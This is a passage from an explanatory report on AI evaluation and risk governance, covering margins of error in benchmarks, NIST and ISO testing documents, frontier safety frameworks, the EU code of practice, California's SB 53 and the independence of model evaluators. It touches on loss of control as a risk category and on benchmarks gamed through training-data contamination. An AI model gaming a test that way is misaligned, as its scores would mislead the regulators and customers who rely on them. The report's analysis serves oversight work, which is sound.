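and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind is therefore probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. If another model scores 83% on a separate set of 500, the margin on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the test hasn't shown which model is better. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them one by one usually narrows the margin.

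The margin is wider if the 500 questions are not independent. If they consist of 100 patient histories with five questions each, and a model that misreads a history gets all five wrong, the test has only 100 independent items and the margin grows to 7.8 points. Following the Network's advice on elicitation also widens the margin. As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score, which leaves 100 to 150 of the 500 and a margin of 6.4 to 7.8 points. Testers with a small benchmark therefore have to choose between finding good prompts and measuring the result precisely.

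NIST AI 800-3, which NIST introduced in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can obscure. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 400 questions right and the same 100 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of about 3.5 points, and rerunning the same questions won't reduce it. A risk analyst nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because customers ask different questions from those in the benchmark.

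The publication recommends considering a family of statistical models that can estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In one simple form, p is the chance of a correct answer and

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with ability 2 would have about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.6. NIST tried this general approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It also showed that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers had little to do with how difficult each question was for the models. A model that handles hard questions may therefore still be unsafe on easy ones.

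The method can also separate errors that a model repeats on particular questions from errors it makes at random. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. The pharmacy would need a different fix for each kind of error. If its chatbot always gets the same 17 of 100 drug combinations wrong, a tester can find and block them. If it gets each combination wrong 17% of the time at random, blocking particular combinations won't help, but asking the model three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 8%.

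Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 representative trials and sees no dangerous answer at all. The highest failure rate that fits this result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.1%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.) If people use the model a million times a day, the result still allows 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one a day, the tester would need three million trials without a failure. An automatic marker that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers would leave people with 15,000 of them to recheck.

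The calculation also requires the trials to resemble real use, but red teams deliberately use the model differently from most customers. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 3,000 attacks, that 1% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

### The testing documents under way

Most documents for standardising these tests cover how to run them but not which results are good enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Like NIST's risk framework, the draft is voluntary.

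The International Network's document builds on that draft and gives outside testers more detailed advice. It grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and a list of agreed practices and open questions that followed two months later, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). If testers follow the advice, another laboratory should be able to see which prompts, settings and scoring method they used and repeat the test. That would be an improvement, because readers can't interpret a 20-point gap between two published scores without knowing what caused it.

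But the Network's advice does not cover red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. Two laboratories could follow it, get the same score on a hacking benchmark and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The Network also says that many of its practices apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but leaves the extra problems of testing agents to other documents. It is also unclear which steps a tester with little money should put first, so small testers may each skip different ones.

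In November, NIST began to fill one of these gaps with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on NIST SP 2400-801, a draft about uplift studies. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Shared methods would help because an uplift study's result depends heavily on who the novices are, how long they have and what the comparison group is allowed to use.

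NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), instead describes a four-stage method that an organisation uses to design its own assessment. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data on what it wants to measure. For the pharmacy, an event might be an afternoon in which pharmacists pose as customers, and a tool might be software that records which questions the filter stops. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework should suit the pharmacy better than a general benchmark would, but a rival chain could use it to design a different assessment, and nobody could compare the two results.

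ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 may come closest to an international test-method standard for generative AI. Singapore proposed it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and it covers benchmarking and red teaming. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia says it builds on Singapore's testing toolkits and should make results easier to reproduce and compare. ISO says it will contain requirements as well as guidance, including on how to interpret results, which the International Network left out. It applies to systems that take and return text, so it may be of limited help with agents that order medicines or operate a computer.

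The specification also relies on Part 7 of the same series, which covers red teaming and is unfinished. ISO describes Part 7 as technology-neutral guidance. It can standardise how teams plan exercises, choose targets and report findings, but teams will still differ in inventiveness, so red-teaming results will probably remain less repeatable than benchmark scores. Part 2, which ISO (2025) has already published, applies existing software-testing standards to AI.

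AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives AI systems one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. It tests each system with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice, which covers health. A group of marking models then counts the answers that break the guidelines. According to MLCommons, the grade depends on how this count compares with those of several reference models, chosen from the best freely available models of modest size.

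A buyer can understand such a grade at once, and it makes a careless developer easy to spot. But a relative grade compares a system with others and doesn't estimate how many people it might hurt. If the reference models improved in a later version of the test, a system with the same failure rate could get a lower grade. Counting answers is also a poor measure of severity, because one usable set of instructions for a weapon could do more damage than hundreds of bad tax tips.

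| Document or programme | What the tester or user still has to decide | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | Which benchmark to use and what score is acceptable | Initial draft from January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistical models | Which kind of accuracy matters and which assumptions are reasonable | Published in February 2026 |
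| NIST AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | Almost the whole content of the assessment | Initial draft from August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801, uplift | How much uplift is acceptable | Initial draft from November 2026; comments close on 22 February 2027 |
| NIST's blind-data programme | What a result means outside the tested subjects | Launched in July 2026 with the first of four phases |
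| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative AI | Not yet clear | Working-group draft, as of June 2026 |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | What the results mean for risk | Published in July 2026 |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | Whether a given grade is good enough for a particular use | Version 1.0, released in December 2024 as the first of a series |

### Teaching to the test

The more people rely on one test, the more a developer gains by doing well on it. Suppose regulators adopted 1,000 public questions about medicines as the standard test for health chatbots. The questions and answers could end up in a developer's training data, either because the developer added them or because copies had spread across the internet. Its chatbot might then score 99% while giving customers advice as bad as before. Regulators could compare developers' scores but would learn almost nothing from them about the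 quality of the chatbots' advice.

Publishing a fixed test is safe to the extent that passing it requires the improvement people want. Kettle makers design their products to pass a published test of handle temperature, but they can't pass without removing the hazard, because a handle that stays cool in the test's plywood corner also stays cool in a kitchen. A benchmark question, however, stands in for thousands of questions people might ask, and a model can learn the answer to one without getting better at the rest.

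NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme tries to avoid this problem by keeping its test data secret. Researchers contribute new datasets, and NIST runs leading models on them. Developers can also submit their own models to be scored in the same way and compared with others. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Participation is voluntary. A good score in quantum science wouldn't show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, and NIST cautions that results from so few datasets may not predict how a model performs elsewhere.

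When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust whoever keeps them. Repeated testing can also distort results, even if no question leaks. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 500 hidden questions. If the errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 83% by luck alone. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes. Even so, whoever runs the test should limit the number of entries or publish the results of all of them.

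A better compromise is to standardise the method and have each tester draw a new sample of questions. A committee could fix how to sample the pharmacy's real questions, how many to use, how pharmacists mark the answers and how to report the margin of error. The scores would be slightly less comparable than with identical questions, but the margin of error would show by how much. A developer could prepare only by making the chatbot better at answering customers. The International Network already recommends much of the necessary record-keeping.

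Standard tests would work well for common failures in a product with a known use. Rare, severe misuse of a general-purpose model is harder to test for, because there is no pool of ordinary cases to sample from and people who want to misuse the model will look for whatever the tests omit. A shared set of tests is still useful as a minimum, because it would stop a developer from leaving out cyberattacks or biology. But red teams also need time to try things that aren't in any standard, and their results will be harder to compare.

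## How do developers decide that risk from the most capable models is acceptable?

A developer can't decide from a test score alone whether a model is safe enough to release, because someone also has to choose how much risk is acceptable. Some older industries have set that limit as a number. In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) equates this to about one failure in 114,000 years of operation.

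Regulators derived the limit from accident records. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. If new designs were to do no worse, system failures could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures this serious and gave each an equal share:

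1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two thresholds for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills any one person outside it. It expects a new plant to keep that risk below one in 10,000. Inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements once the risk is below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it is worth.

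Developers of the most capable AI models have not published limits like these. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) reviewed five leading developers' safety policies, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the policies stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable.

### How a capability threshold works

Developers mostly base their decisions on what a model can do. Their policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI companies made in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later counted 12 developers that had published a framework.

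Say a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A typical framework would have it do the following:

1. It works out how an attack could happen and which parts of it the model might make easier.
2. It sets a threshold, such as "the model gives substantial help to a person with only basic training".
3. During development, it runs quick tests for early signs of this ability. If they find any, it runs slower and more thorough ones.
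4. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft. If it can't make them work, it holds the model back.

Developers define their risk levels and thresholds differently. In the 2025 versions of the frameworks that Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues examined, Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI had two levels, "high" and "critical", while Amazon had a single threshold for each danger. Meta defined some of its thresholds by outcomes.

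### What a threshold leaves out

A model's ability is only one of several things that determine how much harm it does. For deliberate misuse, a simple version of the calculation is

expected deaths a year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × extra chance of success × deaths per success.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and both models have reached the same biological threshold. One developer gives access only to laboratories it has vetted. The other lets anyone download its model, and users can then remove the safeguards. (All the figures are invented.)

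| | Vetted laboratories | Free download |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse it each year | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | 100% |
| Extra chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The second model is 500 times as dangerous as the first, but the threshold reflects only the extra chance of success, which is the same for both. Frameworks partly cover the other rows. Their safeguards should reduce the share of people who succeed in misusing a model, and Meta's framework takes account of how the company plans to release the model. But Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that frameworks often don't explain how their thresholds relate to the likelihood and severity of harm. Quantitative risk models, such as those for cybercrime, are meant to estimate the values in all the rows, but their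 estimates have wide ranges.

Levels with similar names may also represent very different risks. A company might have a "level 4" for weapons and another for AI that automates AI research, with no reason to think the two are equally dangerous. An executive who sees that a model has reached level 3 for weapons and level 4 for automating AI research can't tell which problem to fix first.

### Small increases, rising total

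Some developers ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists, which OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks call "marginal risk". A good argument for this approach is that holding back a model protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download another that gives the same help.

However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a large AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and three companies each release a model only if it raises that chance by no more than half a percentage point compared with what is already available.

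| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Company B | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Company C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

All three companies obey the rule, but the total risk more than doubles. If they had all measured from the original 1%, company B's model would have failed.

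A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but a single company has little reason to adopt one unless its competitors do too or a government limits the total risk. If Company C held its model back, the risk would stay at 1.8% rather than return to 1.0%, and C would lose customers to A and B, which caused the earlier increases.

Developers can also use the idea to decide which dangers a framework covers. OpenAI and Meta both covered a risk only if it was "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow, reversible harm, such as people gradually coming to rely on a model for decisions it makes badly, would fall outside both frameworks.

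### Frameworks beside ISO standards

The Oxford-led comparison by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues set five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, beside standards including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971. It went through risk management stage by stage:

| Stage | What the standards ask for and frameworks often omit or leave unclear | What frameworks add |
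|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Enough staff and money, and continual improvement | Incident reporting and testing by outsiders |
| Risk criteria | Reasons for each limit, linked to likelihood and consequences | Specific abilities that trigger action |
| Identification | A broad search, including the limits of current knowledge | A short list of severe dangers to assess |
| Analysis | Several techniques, with results expressed as likelihood or severity | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
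| Evaluation | A record of how the company compared results with its criteria | Decisions set out beforehand, such as "stop development" |
| Treatment | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Measures made for AI, such as releasing a model in stages |

The largest gap is between analysis and evaluation. Under the standards, analysis should produce a level of risk, which the company then compares with its criteria. Under the frameworks, developers mostly compare model evaluation results with a capability threshold, so nobody has to work out how likely harm is. The frameworks often don't explain how a developer combines the results of several tests. If one biology test suggested that a model was past the threshold and two others suggested that it wasn't, an outsider couldn't predict what the company would do.

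Developers may also reuse earlier assessments less rigorously than medical device makers do. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer rely on the analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could affect hazardous situations. Meta uses comparable models to choose which tests to run, and Anthropic checks whether a new model is notably more capable than earlier ones before deciding whether to do a fuller assessment. Neither company made clear whether it examined the differences between models this way.

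The frameworks do better than Guide 51 where knowledge of AI matters. In Google's framework, for example, testers give a model the kind of extra software that customers will probably add later, so that they don't underestimate what the finished product can do. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but doesn't cover looking for early signs of a dangerous ability. Developers can also revise a framework whenever they like, while ISO reviews its standards every five years.

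The comparison covers only what the companies published, and they may do more internally. It is also a little unfair to criticise the frameworks for not estimating likelihood when none of the general standards explains how to do this for a general-purpose model. The main benefit of ISO 31000 would be to make the companies explain the limits they chose, though it wouldn't hold them to any particular limit.

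### Twelve developers, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, one for each company and criterion, with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact judgement at issue.

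Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between the median and this combined best differs a great deal from one part of risk management to another:

| Part of risk management | Median | Combined best |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
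| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Most companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another. For instance, only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. But a company that copied every good practice in risk analysis and evaluation would still score only 28% in that area. The most likely explanation is that nobody yet knows how to do analysis and evaluation well. However, companies don't need new science to write down how much risk they will accept, and all 12 scored below 25% on that.

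Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. Companies were also generally weak on the risk that people lose control of an AI system, typically describing open research questions and few safeguards they could already use. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry, as the three-company example shows.

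Vague wording makes many commitments hard to check. A company that "may consider" a pause if risk becomes "severe" hasn't committed to anything definite. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which removed a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, but kept its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standard.

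The scores warrant some caution because all six researchers did the work at SaferAI, which promotes its own framework for managing AI risk. The 65 criteria come from that framework, so a developer that managed risk well in a different way could lose marks. SaferAI also helps write formal standards. One of its staff, James Gealy, edits the ISO/IEC specification on testing language models and co-edits the European risk management draft, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. Gealy and two SaferAI colleagues also took part in the Oxford-led comparison, so its similar findings are not fully independent support.

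Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and that some of their judgements were subjective. A company could raise its score just by publishing a longer document, while a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The scores also date from 2025, and companies have since revised some of their frameworks, including Microsoft, whose current version is from February 2026.

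### The EU's code of practice

For the most capable models on the EU market, a framework is more than a voluntary promise. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, gives companies a recognised way to show how they manage "systemic risk", broadly the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. Companies don't have to sign the code, and following it is not conclusive proof that they comply with the AI Act.

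*Identifying risk.* The company lists possible systemic risks, using incident data, information from the EU's AI Office and the types of risk in the code. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified.

To analyse risk, the company gathers background information, such as past incidents and what competing models can do. It runs model evaluations, including open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. It models how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. After release, it continues to monitor the model and normally gives independent evaluators free access to it.

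The company defines risk tiers by the model's capabilities and may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin.

The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at 40% on a set of hacking tasks and the model scores 35%. If better prompts could plausibly add ten points, the company shouldn't treat the model as safely below the tier.

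Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. The samples should help officials spot problems such as a model failing a test only because its software tools crashed.

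The code requires the estimate of probability and severity that frameworks often lack. However, it allows a one-word estimate such as "moderate" and sets no maximum level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level of risk they find acceptable, but must define it in advance so that they can't adjust it just before a release. A company that changes its framework between models has to record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change.

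The code also has a marginal rule, which exempts a company from the commitment to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little. But each time a developer releases a more capable model for download, the exemption may extend to models that other companies previously had to protect.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two criticisms suggest that officials will find companies' answers hard to compare:

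- GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. They also concentrate on ordinary public releases and pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as trusted access programmes.
- Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces the rules against definitions that the companies partly set themselves. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. A public classification of such choices would make them visible and leave companies free to make them.

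Martino Lena's proposal is modest and would help with the problem GovAI describes. If one company stops testing after 50 hours and another after 500, an official who knows this can take the difference into account when reading their results. The official would still have to judge whether either company had tested enough.

Under the code, companies also have to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. It could therefore help with governance, the area where companies have the most to gain from copying others.

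### California's reference to standards

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic risks the law covers as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law defines how severe a catastrophe must be, but doesn't set a maximum probability for one.

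Brookings also reports that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. According to the bill's summary, reproduced by CalMatters, a developer must only describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could probably satisfy that wording by explaining which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 it uses and why it ignores the rest. Even a developer that used the whole standard could still choose its own limit on acceptable risk.

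DLA Piper notes that the framework must also describe the developer's thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to pause if a model scores above 40% on a named test is easier to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate" action. But frameworks are public, so customers and journalists can see which companies chose vaguer wording.

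### A standard for frontier AI

A more specific standard would give laws like SB 53 something firmer to refer to, and one is under way in the United States. On 16 June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited American committee for information technology standards, and the "202x" means that the year of publication is not yet set.

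The project covers all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, including dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. It could set common rules for some of the decisions that frontier safety frameworks now leave to each developer. It is not yet clear whether it will include shared thresholds or only require companies to set their own.

ANSI's announcement doesn't name a sponsor. It quotes Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, who says the standard will ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". It also lists him as moderator of a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is therefore closely involved, which brings in people who know how the models work but also gives the companies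 a chance to turn their existing practices into the standard.

The summit is the latest known public step. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers discussed how to write a lasting standard and how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that don't exist yet, but it doesn't mention a draft standard.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out a plan to work with companies and others to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute, a government body, says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

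### Thresholds or risk limits?

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can measure abilities now. Suppose a government borrowed the less strict of the two nuclear figures and required that the chance of a model's misuse causing a catastrophe stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. If 20 groups tried to cause one each year, each attempt's chance of success could be at most 1 in 200,000. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would need about 600,000 realistic attempts without a success. The 2025 trial of novices doing laboratory work had 153 participants. A trial of that kind can't confirm the risk limit, but a larger one could show whether a model doubles the number of people who complete a task.

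A threshold also lets a developer act before anyone gets hurt. Aviation's limit was based on a long record of crashes, but developers shouldn't wait for a similar record of biological attacks. GovAI's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* argue that developers shouldn't make release decisions by comparing estimated risk with a risk limit. They recommend defining thresholds more broadly, which can include a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards.

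Collman and colleagues object that several frameworks treat a test result as the model's full ability, when it is only a lower bound. Someone may later get the model to do more, for example by training it further. A list of thresholds also covers only dangers that the developer has thought of and feels able to define. Anthropic recognised in its policy that very persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand it well enough.

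They want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from causes nobody has identified, and to revise the estimate as they learn. They believe that superintelligence built with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster, but one can reject that view and still agree that a list of separate thresholds doesn't measure total risk. Their suspicion that companies avoid publishing a total because an honest one would make them look reckless is harder to support. A company might also withhold its estimate because the range would be enormous.

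A developer can use a threshold to decide when to act and a rough estimate of risk to explain why it set the threshold there. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend that future standards link the two in this way. Suppose the developer that served only vetted laboratories decides to offer its model as a free download. The model's abilities haven't changed, so it crosses no new threshold. But if the developer had published its estimate of 0.001 expected deaths a year, it would have to publish a new estimate of 0.5 and explain why that was acceptable.

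## Who checks a risk analysis, and does certification reduce harm?

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind a developer's published estimate of 0.5 expected deaths a year, so someone has to check it for them. The provider itself will do this for most high-risk AI systems in Europe, while an evaluator chosen by the developer usually does it for the most capable models. A company can also pay an outside auditor to certify that it manages AI according to ISO/IEC 42001. Studies of older management standards suggest that certification reduces injuries and pollution somewhat, although safer firms are also more likely to apply. There is no comparable evidence for AI standards yet.

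### The chain behind a certificate

A pharmacy chain that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors. An accreditation body has assessed the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work, and the Global ACI arrangement lets people in other countries rely on that assessment. For example, Schellman, an American assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued Anthropic's certificate in January 2025. Firms can also sell certificates without accreditation, so a customer should check the certificate for an accreditation body's name.

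ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems. Under the general standard, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system normally has to wait two years before certifying it, and the people who did the audit can't decide on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how much time they should spend on the audit.

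An auditor who had only looked at quality management might accept the pharmacy chain's monthly sample of 500 answers because the chain's procedure says 500. An auditor who understood sampling error would ask whether 500 is enough, but wouldn't find the answer in either standard.

### What an auditor samples

The auditors first read the chain's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and check records to find out whether the chain does what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors come back at least once a year.

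They can't read everything. Suppose the chain changed its filter 40 times last year and a pharmacist failed to approve four of the changes. If the auditor picks five changes at random, the chance of missing all four is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 57%.

The auditor also mostly samples evidence about the chatbot rather than its answers. If the chain's pharmacists mark those answers too generously, the records may still look perfect.

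A dishonest company can deceive its certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's quality system for years without discovering this, because staff hid the evidence before announced visits. Inspectors from the French regulator discovered the silicone in 2010. TÜV Rheinland has argued that it was a victim of the deception and that its job did not include testing the implants.

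An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system within a stated scope. It does not show that a particular model passed a test, and certified companies are not allowed to put the certification mark on a product. A developer that gets its certificate in January can release a new model in March under the same certificate, months before the auditors return.

Certificate counts are also a weak measure of how widely companies use a standard. ISO's yearly survey depends on certifiers to report their numbers. Its total for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, fell by about a third in 2023, largely because data from China were missing.

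### Systems that providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but mostly not by an outsider. When the Act does require one, the outsider is called a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for the job. The main rules are:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
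| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product |

A company that sells a CV-scoring tool can analyse its own risks, test its own software, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Authorities can inspect its work afterwards. The rule for biometric systems depends on the delayed European standards. If the standard on risk management still isn't cited when the duties begin in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't written common specifications, makers of facial recognition systems will need a notified body to assess them.

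Self-assessment can work fairly well when outsiders can repeat the test. Kettle makers also declare for themselves that their products meet EU safety law, but a competitor or an authority can buy the kettle, repeat the test and expose a false declaration. An authority could do the same with pairs of CVs if it had access to the tool and a pass mark to apply. Without an agreed pass mark, it could confirm the company's measurement but would still have to argue about whether the result was acceptable.

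### Choosing the evaluator of a frontier model

No accreditation system exists for evaluators of the most capable models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Otherwise, the developer usually selects the evaluator and decides what it may see.

Anthropic has gone further than most in giving access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and evaluators shouldn't hold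 shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's staff are to test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. It can therefore meet a rule against holding shares and still have a commercial reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

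METR's critics see a different conflict of interest. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic AI risk.

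In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its access has grown since then, but it still can't stop a release.

The critics are right that this would not count as independence in accounting. But few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with, trained with or befriended people at the companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave evaluators who are independent but easier to fool. A practical compromise would be for METR's staff to do the work while someone without those ties chooses them, pays them and decides what they may publish.

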